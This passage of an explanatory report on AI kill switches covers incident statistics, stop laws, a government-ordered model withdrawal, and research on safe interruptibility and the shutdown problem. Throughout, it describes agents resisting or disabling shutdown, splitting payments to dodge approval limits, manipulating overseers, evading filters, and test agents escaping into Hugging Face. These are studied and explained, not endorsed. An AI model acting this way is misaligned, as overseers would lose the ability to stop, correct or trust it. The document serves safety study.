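So nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or 80%. In 632 of these, a stop was possible but did not happen. "Lack of authority" means that the system could technically have been stopped, but nobody had the legal power to stop it or to make someone else do so. One example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used for years in bail and sentencing decisions despite documented inaccuracy and racial skew. "Lack of technology" covers cases such as a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky.

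Only 32 of the 241 stops came from a technical cut-off inside the system. Companies withdrew their own products in 76 cases, government agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. A withdrawal after the harm is complete doesn't count as a stop, so Perez recorded none when a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall, although the mall took its robots off patrol within days.

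For agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, the split between authority and technology reverses. Authority was missing in 5 incidents and technology in 30. But of those 30, 15 involved vehicles, 8 robots, and only 6 software agents. The result therefore applies better to a car that can't detect a hazard than to an invoice agent, whose owner can usually cancel a bank key.

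The figures also imply that unused stops were more common than missing ones among agentic systems. Of 120 agentic incidents, about 38 ended in a stop and 35 had no stop available, which leaves about 47 in which a stop was available but nobody used it.

These numbers describe reported incidents, so they don't measure how often AI failures are stopped in general. A quick stop that prevents harm may never be reported. The classifications are also uncertain. Before Perez resolved the disagreements, the two models agreed in only 60% of incidents on whether a stop was feasible. Perez put many of the disputed cases under "available but unused", which may make that category too large. Perez also checked 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the classification of five.

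The most disputable coding choice concerns deepfakes and other AI-generated content that spreads through online platforms. A coding rule assigned these cases to lack of authority because the main thing missing was a legal duty to remove the content. One could equally say that platforms lack a reliable way to detect it beforehand. When Perez reversed the rule in 78 cases where it had settled a disagreement, lack of authority still accounted for 68% of the missing stops. But both models had cited the rule in 249 of the 506 cases assigned to lack of authority. Moving all 249 to lack of technology would leave 257 cases of missing authority, or 41% of the total. The claim that law is the main gap therefore depends largely on how one classifies deepfakes.

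### Why available stops go unused

Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The steps trapped him, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Perez recounts that riders walked past for more than twenty minutes. Some tried to help, but nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them until a transit employee did at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

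The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The contrast suggests that people need to know in advance that they may, and should, press the button, though two incidents can't prove that the campaign worked. Washington's transit authority once kept its escalator buttons inconspicuous to deter pranksters, and put up prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider.

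People with the training and formal authority to stop don't always do so. Airline pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but Perez cites a finding that they do so in only about 3% of such approaches. A pilot who continues usually lands safely, which makes continuing seem reasonable the next time.

People who supervise automated systems are also prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to a machine even when it is wrong. Their attention fades, too, when they rarely have to intervene. A clerk who has watched an invoice agent make 5,000 correct payments may assume that a strange payment has a good explanation. Some people instead override a machine that is right, so telling staff to be more suspicious could produce more wrongful stops.

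Reviewers who face many false alarms can also develop *approval fatigue*, the habit of approving requests without reading them. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. That rate doesn't measure carelessness, because most of the requests may have been fine. A company can measure it more directly by inserting a few harmless test requests that staff should refuse and counting how many they approve. It can also reduce the number of requests by letting fixed rules approve routine payments to known suppliers.

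Companies may also have reasons not to stop a system they know is misbehaving. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that unplugging a local system is technically trivial, but that competitive and operational costs discourage companies from doing it. The employee who can order a stop may worry about those costs too. A rule against punishing anyone for stopping a system in good faith would help. So would naming a deputy for each person with stopping authority, so that an agent doesn't keep running because the manager is on a flight.

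### What the law requires as of December 2026

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in seven. Only three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping an AI system while it runs. The other four mostly concern services or permission to use a system.

| Law | Who may stop a running system | What triggers the stop |
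|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The company using the system, through the person it assigns to oversee it | The company has reason to think that the system presents a risk |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency may request a shutdown | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers and providers, and state agencies that can require them to act | A serious incident |

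Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to let a human overseer interrupt the system through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. The Act doesn't define a safe state. It also doesn't let any public authority use the stop procedure, although national authorities can have a dangerous system withdrawn from the market or recalled. The Act's obligations take effect in stages, and the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone those for high-risk systems, so a company should check which date applies to its product.

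Article 26(5) separately requires the company using a high-risk system to suspend it if there is reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk. But the provider writes those instructions and knows far more about the system, so the company may not have the information to recognise when it is legally required to stop.

South Korea's law has a different gap, because a company could receive a binding request to use a shutdown mechanism that it never had to build. Article 60 requires a developer or provider to comply with a shutdown request unless it has good cause not to, but the science minister can only recommend that companies adopt emergency-shutdown measures. A newer Korean AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

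Vietnam's law, in force since 1 March 2026, divides the responsibilities more clearly. After a serious incident, Article 12 requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall the system and to notify the authorities, who can also require a suspension. For systems already running when the law took effect, Article 35 temporarily lets the authorities act on a risk of serious harm before any incident.

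The United States has no federal law of this kind. A bill in Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would create one for large AI companies. It would cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, if the company offers them to others through a hosted service or similar channel and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

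The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after a "covered incident". Such incidents include unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. They also include sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring mechanism, and loss of control, even if nobody is hurt. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. An audit or inspection would then verify compliance. Disobeying could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

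The bill's definition covers these incidents only if they happen outside structured testing. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test, so lawyers could argue about whether that incident counts. Congress would do well to settle this before passing the bill, because developers deliberately run models with fewer safeguards during tests.

Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. Hall reported in mid-September that it was still in committee, and Feldgoise and colleagues still described AI kill switches as proposals in November. McEachran (2026) reports in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that House members introduced two related bills in September, the AI Emergency Button Act and the Stop Rogue AI Act. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling AI agents.

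California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on 18 September 2026 with the announced purpose of accelerating independent oversight and "advanc[ing] the creation of an AI kill switch". This wording suggests that the order prepares for a power to stop AI systems more than it grants one. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

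### The June 2026 withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The most prominent government stop of an AI model so far was not based on any of these laws. According to Perez, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers received Claude Mythos 5, a version with some safeguards lifted.

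On Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department issued an unpublished export-control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages and made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July, after training a filter to block a known way around the safeguards.

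Anthropic could cut off access to its own models, but it had no way to cut off only the foreign nationals the directive was aimed at. The narrowest control that would satisfy the directive applied to everyone, so American users lost access too. A company that expects orders based on nationality would need to verify its users' nationality in advance, which would reduce their privacy.

The government's authority and evidence were both in dispute. An executive order on advanced AI, signed about a week earlier, didn't specify who could halt a model. The government cited a demonstrated way around the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted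 a legal process "grounded in technical facts".

Without the government's evidence, it is hard to judge whether the stop was justified. If officials knew of an imminent attack, 19 days without Fable 5 may have been a minor loss by comparison. If they knew only of the published method, blocking the affected kinds of request for all users might have been enough. The AI Kill Switch Act probably wouldn't have helped the officials, because a user's trick for getting past a filter isn't clearly an incident the Act covers.

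A company whose invoice agent relied on Fable 5 would have lost its model on a Friday with little or no warning. The agent's program would have kept running, but without a model to propose new payments. To keep paying suppliers, the company would have needed either a second model that it had already tested with its gateway or clerks who still knew how to enter payments by hand.

### For and against a mandatory kill switch

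Supporters of a mandatory kill switch argue that companies can't be relied on to build or use one voluntarily. A statement published by Rep. Lieu's office points out that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems. Another statement says that developers who can stop their agents will be able to deploy them in more demanding markets, much as good brakes let a car go faster.

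A clear legal power can also be used quickly. After the second fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, the US aviation regulator grounded the aircraft within days, before investigators had established the cause. Flights resumed only after the required repairs. The grounding had a named authority, a public order and a condition for ending it, but nothing equivalent was published for the withdrawal of Fable 5. The AI Kill Switch Act would add some accountability by requiring a report to Congress on every order and allowing the affected company to go to court.

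Opponents worry about the harm a stop can do. McEachran warns that shutting off a widely used model could disrupt organisations around the world. Under the bill, the Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when setting the requirements, and the bill lists switching to a backup system as one possible measure. But a backup helps only if the customer has one, and the bill mainly regulates the developer.

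A stop can also be wrong. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the suspension for treating every rig as equally dangerous, and the government issued a similar one. Perez notes that rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the stop would stay in force during the review. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The bill sets no expiry date for orders.

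People also misuse stop controls deliberately. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018. Fewer people would be able to shut down an AI system, but an official could use that power against a company that had displeased the government, and a hacker who gained access could stop a service that millions of people rely on.

Most of these objections concern the power to order a stop, and are weaker against requiring companies to be able to carry one out. A company that can suspend one account or one kind of request has less reason to shut down everything, so requiring narrow controls would probably reduce collateral damage. The power to order a stop needs more safeguards. Perez proposes that emergency orders state their reasons, specify what must happen before service resumes, and expire after a short period unless the government shows they are still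 necessary. These limits wouldn't delay the first hours of a stop, when speed matters most.

Even a well-designed mandate would leave some systems out of reach. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't switch off the copies. Vermeer told Hall that existing tools can isolate a system if defenders know where it is running, but that doing so worldwide would be "an almost impossible thing to do". If a copy is running on a rented server abroad, perhaps only the server's owner and its network and electricity suppliers could stop it.

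## Training an agent that does not learn to avoid interruption

An operator may have to stop a system often. Repeated emergency stops don't change how a fuel pump works, but they may change how a program behaves if it is still learning. Each stop reduces the reward that the program is trained to increase, so it can learn habits that make stops rarer without planning to avoid them. Some learning methods produce such habits and others don't, and researchers have proved which ones do for simple agents.

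### Learning from reward

*Reinforcement learning* trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. The agent's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to collect more reward over time. Developers use this method for robots and as one stage in training language models.

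Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ, a reward one step away counts γ times as much as an immediate one, a reward two steps away γ² times, and so on. If γ is 0.5, an agent that earns 1 at every step has a total *value* of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which comes to 2.

Many simple agents keep a table of *Q-values*. The entry Q(*s*, *a*) estimates the total value of taking action *a* in state *s* and continuing from there. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest entry, but it sometimes explores by picking one at random, since otherwise it might never discover a better action.

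### The warehouse robot

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can stay inside a warehouse and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1. Carrying has the higher reward because it matters more to the owner. But half the time it rains, and an operator shuts the robot down and brings it inside, so the robot gets no reward for the trip.

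Suppose a trip takes as long as a sorting job. Trips then earn 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 from sorting, so a robot that learns from these averages will stay inside and sort. If it can't tell the weather in advance, it will stay inside on dry days too. The same would happen whenever the operator interrupted more than 40% of trips. The operator only wanted to keep the robot dry, but the shutdowns also changed the task it learned.

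If the robot could disable the shutdown button, its average reward per trip would rise from 0.5 to 1, so training would favour that as well. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) points out that an agent may also learn to turn itself off instead, if that gives it a higher total reward than carrying on.

An agent can learn to avoid refusals just as it can learn to avoid shutdowns. Suppose the invoice agent earns a point for every invoice it settles on the same day, and the gateway holds payments above 10,000 euros for a manager. Splitting a 12,000-euro invoice into two payments below that limit would settle it immediately, so training would reinforce splitting. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) mentions an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter on its actions.

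Deleting the interrupted runs from the training data would work in the rain example, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that it can introduce a bias of its own. Suppose a robot falls on a certain staircase one time in five, and the operator always presses the button as it falls. Without those runs, the data contains only successful descents, and the robot learns that the staircase is safe.

### Making the interruption part of the agent

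Orseau and Armstrong instead describe an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. Their scheme has three parts, written ⟨*I*, θ, π^INT⟩:

- The *initiation function* *I* gives a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the history so far calls for an interruption. It might be 1 when an operator sends a signal or when the robot reaches the edge of a cliff.
- The number θ, also between 0 and 1, limits how reliably the agent responds. It can change from step to step, and it has to rise towards 1 over time.
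- The *interruption policy* π^INT determines what the agent does while interrupted, such as stopping or stepping back from the cliff.

If π is the agent's ordinary policy, the probability that it takes action *a* after history *h* is

θ*I*(*h*) × π^INT(*a* | *h*) + (1 − θ*I*(*h*)) × π(*a* | *h*)

If θ is 0.9 and the operator's signal sets *I* to 1, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability 0.9 and ignores the signal with probability 0.1. Orseau and Armstrong treat θ as part of the agent rather than its environment because it describes how the agent responds to the signal, not how often the operator sends it.

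If the shutdown counts as part of the environment, the warehouse robot's action "carry box" sometimes earns 1 and sometimes 0, and a good learner should account for that. If the shutdown instead replaces the robot's action, then in the rain the robot performs "shut down" as though it had chosen to. Carrying a box still earns 1 every time and shutting down earns 0, so a robot that stores the two values separately can still learn that carrying boxes is best.

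This works only if the training record contains the action the robot actually took. If the software logs "carry box" whenever the robot intended to carry one, the zeros from rainy days count against carrying, and the bias returns.

### What "safely interruptible" means

An agent is *safely interruptible* if, however often people have interrupted it, it learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it again. To put this in symbols, let *h*ₜ be everything that has happened up to step *t*, including interruptions. Let V\*(*h*ₜ) be the highest value any policy could achieve from that point if interruptions stopped, and let V^π(*h*ₜ) be the value of the agent's own policy π under the same condition. The policy is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, there is some sequence of θ rising to 1 for which

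V\*(*h*ₜ) − V^π(*h*ₜ) → 0 as *t* → ∞

with probability 1. This is the strong form. The weak form requires only that the average of this gap over all steps so far goes to zero, which allows occasional lapses if they become rare enough.

The definition excludes future interruptions from the agent's score, even though they will continue. If the score included them, the high-scoring agent would be the robot that stays indoors.

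### A two-state example

Orseau and Armstrong give a small example of an agent that fails this test because it maximises the reward it actually receives. The discount factor is 0.5. In state 1, action *a* earns 1 and leads to state 2, while action *b* earns 0.9 and leaves the agent in state 1. In state 2, action *a* earns 1 again, but with probability θ an interruption forces the agent to take action *b*, which earns 0.

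Without interruptions, always taking *a* is worth 2. Staying in state 1 with action *b* is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5), or 1.8, so *a* is better.

With interruptions, the first step still earns 1. The second earns 1 − θ on average and counts half. Even if every later step earned the full 1, those steps would add only 0.5. Always taking *a* is therefore worth at most

1 + 0.5(1 − θ) + 0.5 = 2 − 0.5θ

When θ is 0.5, this limit is 1.75, and the true value is lower because interruptions can also reduce the agent's reward on later steps. Staying in state 1 is still worth 1.8, because nobody interrupts the agent there. The limit is below 1.8 whenever θ exceeds 0.4. Since θ has to rise to 1, the agent that maximises its actual reward eventually stays in state 1 permanently.

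If the interruptions then stopped, this agent would keep earning 1.8 when it could earn 2, because it would still avoid the place where they happened. The gap of 0.2 never shrinks, so the agent isn't safely interruptible even in the weak sense.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are standard ways to fill in a Q-table. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, receives reward *r* and arrives in state *s*′, both methods move the entry for (*s*, *a*) part of the way towards a new estimate. The learning rate α sets how far.

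| Method | New value of Q(*s*, *a*) | Next action used in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | (1 − α) Q(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′)] | The one with the highest entry in *s*′ |
| Sarsa | (1 − α) Q(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ Q(*s*′, *a*′)] | The one the agent actually takes in *s*′ |

In the two-state example, suppose the tables already hold the correct uninterrupted values for state 2, which are 2 for action *a* and 1 for action *b* (a reward of 0 now, plus half of a later value of 2). The agent takes *a* in state 1, earns 1 and reaches state 2, where an interruption forces it to take *b*.

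Q-learning estimates the value of the first move as 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, the same as without the interruption. Its estimate for staying in state 1 is 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so it still ranks *a* higher. Sarsa uses the forced action, so its estimate for the first move is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. If half the visits are interrupted, Sarsa's estimates average 1.75, and it comes to rank staying in state 1 higher.

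Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense and that Sarsa isn't, even in the weak sense. They also show that one change to how Sarsa updates its table makes it safely interruptible in the strong sense. The modified version, Safe-Sarsa, draws the next action used in the update from the agent's ordinary policy instead of using the action the interruption imposed.

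Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning it can learn the best policy while following another, whereas Sarsa is *on-policy* and learns the value of its actual behaviour. Whether a method learns to avoid interruption depends on what it converges to. Langlois and Everitt show that an on-policy method can ignore interruptions, using a version of Sarsa that works like Safe-Sarsa. They also extend the Q-learning result to any outside change to an agent's actions, including a filter that inspects the whole policy before letting the agent act.

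### The price of exploring

The proofs for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa assume that the number of states is finite, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that rewards are bounded. Learning rates must shrink, but slowly enough that the agent never stops learning. The agent must also settle on the actions that look best while still trying every action in every state infinitely often.

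Interruptions make this last condition hard to meet. If the operator always stops the robot at the warehouse door, the robot never finds out what carrying boxes is worth, so θ has to stay below 1 during training. In one schedule that works, the agent explores with probability *c*/√*n* on its *n*th visit to a state and ignores an interruption with probability *c*′/√*n*, where *c* and *c*′ are constants no greater than 1. The chance of doing both is *cc*′/*n*. The sum of 1/*n* grows without limit, so the agent keeps getting chances to explore. If both probabilities were 1/*n* instead, the chance of doing both would be 1/*n*², whose sum never exceeds 1.65, and exploration could eventually stop.

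The sum of 1/*n* grows very slowly, though. If both constants are 1 and the operator interrupts on every visit, the agent would explore freely on only about 14 of a million visits to a state.

The agent also sometimes ignores a stop. With *c*′ set to 1, the chance of this is 10% on the hundredth visit to a state and 1% on the ten-thousandth. A smaller *c*′ makes the agent ignore fewer stops but slows its learning. ISO 13850 doesn't allow a machine's emergency stop to work this way, because it requires the stop to override everything else in every mode. A robot trained this way therefore needs a separate cut-off that doesn't go through the learning software.

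But a hard cut-off during training can bring the old bias back, because it ends the run early and the agent loses the reward it would have earned. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) proposes moving the interrupted agent into a simulation. The agent continues to receive simulated observations and rewards while the operator controls the real robot, so it never learns to associate the button with lost reward. This requires a simulation good enough to stand in for the real task.

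### An ideal agent

Q-tables suit small worlds, but the usual worry about off-switches concerns agents far more capable than a box-sorting robot. Orseau and Armstrong offered a counterexample to some writers' argument that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. They used an ideal agent, designed by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, that no real computer could run. The agent goes through a list of all deterministic environments that a computer program could generate, finds the first one that fits everything it has observed, and takes the best actions for that environment. It occasionally explores at random to rule out wrong guesses.

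Orseau and Armstrong made the agent explore somewhat more often and let θ rise as 1 − 1/log(*t* + 1). They proved that this agent is safely interruptible, in the weak sense, in every deterministic computable environment. The proof relies on long bursts of exploration without interruption. If a wrong guess about the environment greatly reduces the agent's reward, some short sequence of actions will expose the mistake. Uninterrupted bursts long enough to include that sequence occur infinitely often, so the agent eventually discards every such guess.

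The theorem shows that being highly capable doesn't by itself make an agent resist interruption. It doesn't apply to environments with true randomness, and it doesn't establish how long it takes for the agent's lapses to become rare.

### Several agents learning at once

A safely interruptible learner can still pick up a bias from interruptions to another agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn reward for arriving quickly and lose some for driving too close. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he avoids braking when Bob's car is close behind because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely. Adam's controls still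 work, but with Bob's car so close, he may be afraid to use them on a snowy day.

With several learners, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, so the original definition no longer works well. El Mhamdi and colleagues replace it with *dynamic safe interruptibility*, which requires that every agent can still try every action in every state infinitely often, and that the probability of interruption does not affect how an agent updates its Q-values after a given state and action.

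Q-learning meets this standard if each agent can observe what all the others did, but not if each agent observes only its own actions. The paper proves the negative result with a game in which two agents each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward only if their choices match. Suppose the second agent currently prefers 1, explores at random 20% of the time, and has to play 1 when interrupted. If the first agent plays 0, the two match 10% of the time without interruptions, but only 1% of the time if the second agent is interrupted on 90% of steps. The first agent can't tell why its reward fell, so it learns that 0 is a bad choice.

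The remedy is to signal every agent whenever any of them has been interrupted, and to have them all discard that step. The same deletion went wrong on the staircase, but it works here because the interruption depends on the state and the chosen actions, not on how the step turns out, so deletion removes good and bad outcomes in equal proportion. It can waste a lot of data. If interruptions hit each of ten agents independently on 10% of steps, only 35% of the steps remain.

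### Neural networks

Modern agents use neural networks instead of tables, and the proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa don't apply to networks. A network generalises from one state to another, and El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that it may therefore overfit to the states that interruptions push the agent into.

Leike and colleagues tested two neural-network agents in a small grid that represents a warehouse. The direct route to the goal passes through a cell that, half the time, freezes the agent for the rest of the run. A button on a longer route disables the freezing. After a million training steps, the on-policy agent, A2C, had learned to press the button. The off-policy agent, Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, ignored the button, as the theory predicts. But the researchers first had to change Rainbow's code so that it learned from the action carried out rather than the one it had proposed.

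Langlois and Everitt used four simpler methods to train agents in a similar grid and in another that contains a bottle of whisky. Drinking the whisky earns the agent a small reward but makes many of its later moves random, so its goal is harder to reach.

| Method | Disables the off-switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, updated with the agent's own choice | No | Yes |
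| Sarsa, updated with the action carried out | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies, which search for the policy with the most reward | Yes | No |

No method did the right thing in both grids. A learner that ignores changes to its actions will accept an off-switch, but it won't protect itself from damage that makes it clumsy. Langlois and Everitt note that a designer can get both right by deciding which changes the learner treats as part of the environment. This requires someone to distinguish interruptions from damage in advance.

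In a third test, a supervisor simulated each agent before letting it do a real task, and stopped the real run if the agent cheated in the simulation. Q-learning cheated in both places, so the supervisor kept catching it. The evolution strategies produced a policy that behaved well in the simulation and cheated in the real task. Q-learning earned much less reward, but its behaviour made the faulty reward obvious, which is why Langlois and Everitt consider it arguably preferable.

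In the more recent *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drones to avoid other aircraft while a supervisor sometimes took over the steering. During a takeover, the part of the network that chooses actions did not learn from the supervisor's moves, but the part that predicts future reward did. Those predictions could in principle teach a drone to avoid situations that lead to a takeover. The experiment doesn't settle whether this happens, because takeovers in training began at random times, so there were few such situations to avoid.

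An agent can accept an interruption without resistance and still be dangerous when it resumes. Conrad and colleagues' main finding concerns this danger in drones that carry a memory from step to step, which a takeover disturbs. They ran each flight twice from the same starting conditions, once with takeovers and once without. With a single takeover of 20 steps, or two seconds, the interrupted flight failed and the uninterrupted one succeeded in 48% of pairs. With four takeovers of five steps each, the figure was about 30%. Wiping the memory afterwards led to more collisions. Telling the network when a takeover was happening worked much better, and the best design cut later collisions by 74%.

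### Language models

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) instead change the reward used to train language models. They extend gridworld experiments by Thornley and colleagues in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. Their method, DReST, gives the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length. The agent learns to pursue its goal well however long the run is, but to choose at random between shorter and longer runs, so it should have little reason to give anything up to delay shutdown.

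*Towards Shutdownable Agents* then tested the trained models in a new kind of situation, where a model could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. According to the paper's online summary, training reduced the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. This is progress, but an agent that interferes with its shutdown three times in ten still needs an outside control. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that technical solutions to the shutdown problem make models perform worse. The DReST models did nearly as well as possible on their training measure of usefulness, but that is weak evidence of how they would perform on long, complicated jobs.

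Some recent papers use "interruptible" in a different sense. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) tests how well models answer when someone cuts their reasoning short or changes the facts partway through, and *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests whether web agents adapt to a revised request. A model that does well on both tests could still learn to avoid its off-switch.

### How far the guarantee reaches

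Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has already specified the correct reward. If the reward is wrong, safe interruptibility preserves the mistake. Suppose the warehouse robot earns 1 for each box, loses nothing for knocking over shelves, and takes a short cut through them. However often an operator stops it, it will go back to the short cut, because the stops don't affect what it learns. The operator has to correct the reward as well as press the button.

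The theory also does not cover planned stops. If the operator shuts the robot down at 2 a.m. every night, the robot should put down any fragile box at 1:59. But a robot that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it has no reason to put the box down. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

The guarantee also covers only the behavior the agent eventually learns, not how it behaves while learning. It assumes that the stop signal arrives and that the interruption policy runs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to build stop mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning, as privileges of the surrounding system. Such mechanisms still work if training has failed.

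MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the 2016 work as an attempt to formalise one piece of corrigibility, the broader property of accepting correction. The largest gap in the method concerns agents that understand their situation. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, objects that the method changes only what an agent learns after an actual interruption. An agent that foresees its first shutdown, and realises that it must keep running to reach its goal, could act to prevent shutdown before anyone has pressed the button.

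The theorem about the ideal agent does not answer this, even though that agent plans ahead. Its guesses about the world cover only how the world responds to its actions, and the scheme presents each interruption as one of those actions. The agent plans as if it will always carry out its own future choices, so the button never appears in its plans. A language model trained on text about off-switches, however, can represent one from the start. Yudkowsky adds that a sufficiently advanced agent that knew about its interruption code would have no reason to keep it. Utility indifference, an older proposal by Armstrong, is meant to handle such agents by compensating them for the utility they would lose if interrupted.

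## Giving a planning agent reasons to accept the off-switch

A planning agent can work against its off-switch before anyone has used it. The agent picks the action with the highest *expected utility*, which is the sum of the values of the action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a shutdown would lower this total and the agent can easily prevent it, it will. Safe interruptibility doesn't address this problem. Researchers have therefore tried to make accepting a stop the choice with the highest expected utility, by changing what the agent values or how sure it is of those values.

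### Resistance without a wish to survive

Suppose the invoice agent scores one point for each invoice paid and has 100 to pay today. There is a 30% chance that a manager will switch it off at noon, with 60 invoices still unpaid. If the agent leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82. If it first disables the switch, which takes as long as paying two invoices, its expected score is 98. It therefore disables the switch, although it gets no points for staying on. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it this way: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". If a second copy of the agent were certain to pay the other 60 invoices after a shutdown, the first copy would have no reason to disable the switch.

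Writing a shutdown routine into the agent's program doesn't solve the problem. The entry *Utility indifference* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, explains that an agent able to edit its own code and predict the routine's effect on its goal will have a reason to delete the routine.

Some philosophers think this argument proves less than it seems to. Thorstad points out that an agent may have many goals, including respect for people's wishes, and that these could outweigh the benefit of staying on. J. Dmitri Gallow has argued that if an agent's desires were picked at random, the odds that it would favour its own survival would be no better than even. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, replies that the argument doesn't depend on how common various goals are, because an early shutdown makes success less likely for any goal that takes time to achieve. Clark concedes that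 this shows the direction of the incentive but not its size. If disabling the switch took as long as paying 20 invoices, the agent would expect 80 points from disabling it and would leave it alone.

Clark also argues that kind goals don't remove the incentive to avoid being stopped. Suppose an agent maximises the total welfare of a million people, and ten of them can order it to stop. Killing everyone would defeat its goal. But manipulating the ten, even if it ruined their lives, would reduce total welfare by only about one part in 100,000, and the agent would gain overall if avoiding a stop was worth more than that. This calculation assumes that the agent adds up everyone's welfare, that the harm stays with the ten, and that the agent sees no value in being corrected. Clark considers the last assumption the easiest to challenge. An agent that thinks its overseers might be right has a reason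 to keep them free to stop it.

### The shutdown problem and utility indifference

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the word "corrigible" for AI systems that accept correction from their creators. They studied a small part of this, the *shutdown problem*, which is to find a utility function for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should meet five conditions:

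- It shuts down safely when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the press.
- It has no incentive to cause the press.
- It passes the same behaviour on to any new system it builds and keeps it when it changes its own code.
- It otherwise does its job well.

A designer could give the agent one score for doing its job while the off-button is unpressed and another for shutting down properly once somebody presses it, but the agent then has a reason to influence the button whenever it can score higher in one case than in the other. Suppose the agent's best plan earns 100 if the button stays unpressed and 10 if it is pressed. The agent gains 90 by keeping the button unpressed. If the designer raises the score for shutting down to 150, the agent gains 50 by getting somebody to press the button, perhaps by frightening the operators. The designer can't make the two scores equal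 in advance, because nobody knows exactly what the agent will be able to achieve.

Armstrong's *utility indifference* makes the agent calculate the difference itself. If *N* is the best score it can expect from normal work and *S* is the best it can expect from shutting down, the agent adds a bonus to the shutdown score:

θ = *N* − *S*

Here θ is 100 − 10 = 90, so a pressed button is also worth 100, and the agent gains nothing by preventing or causing a press.

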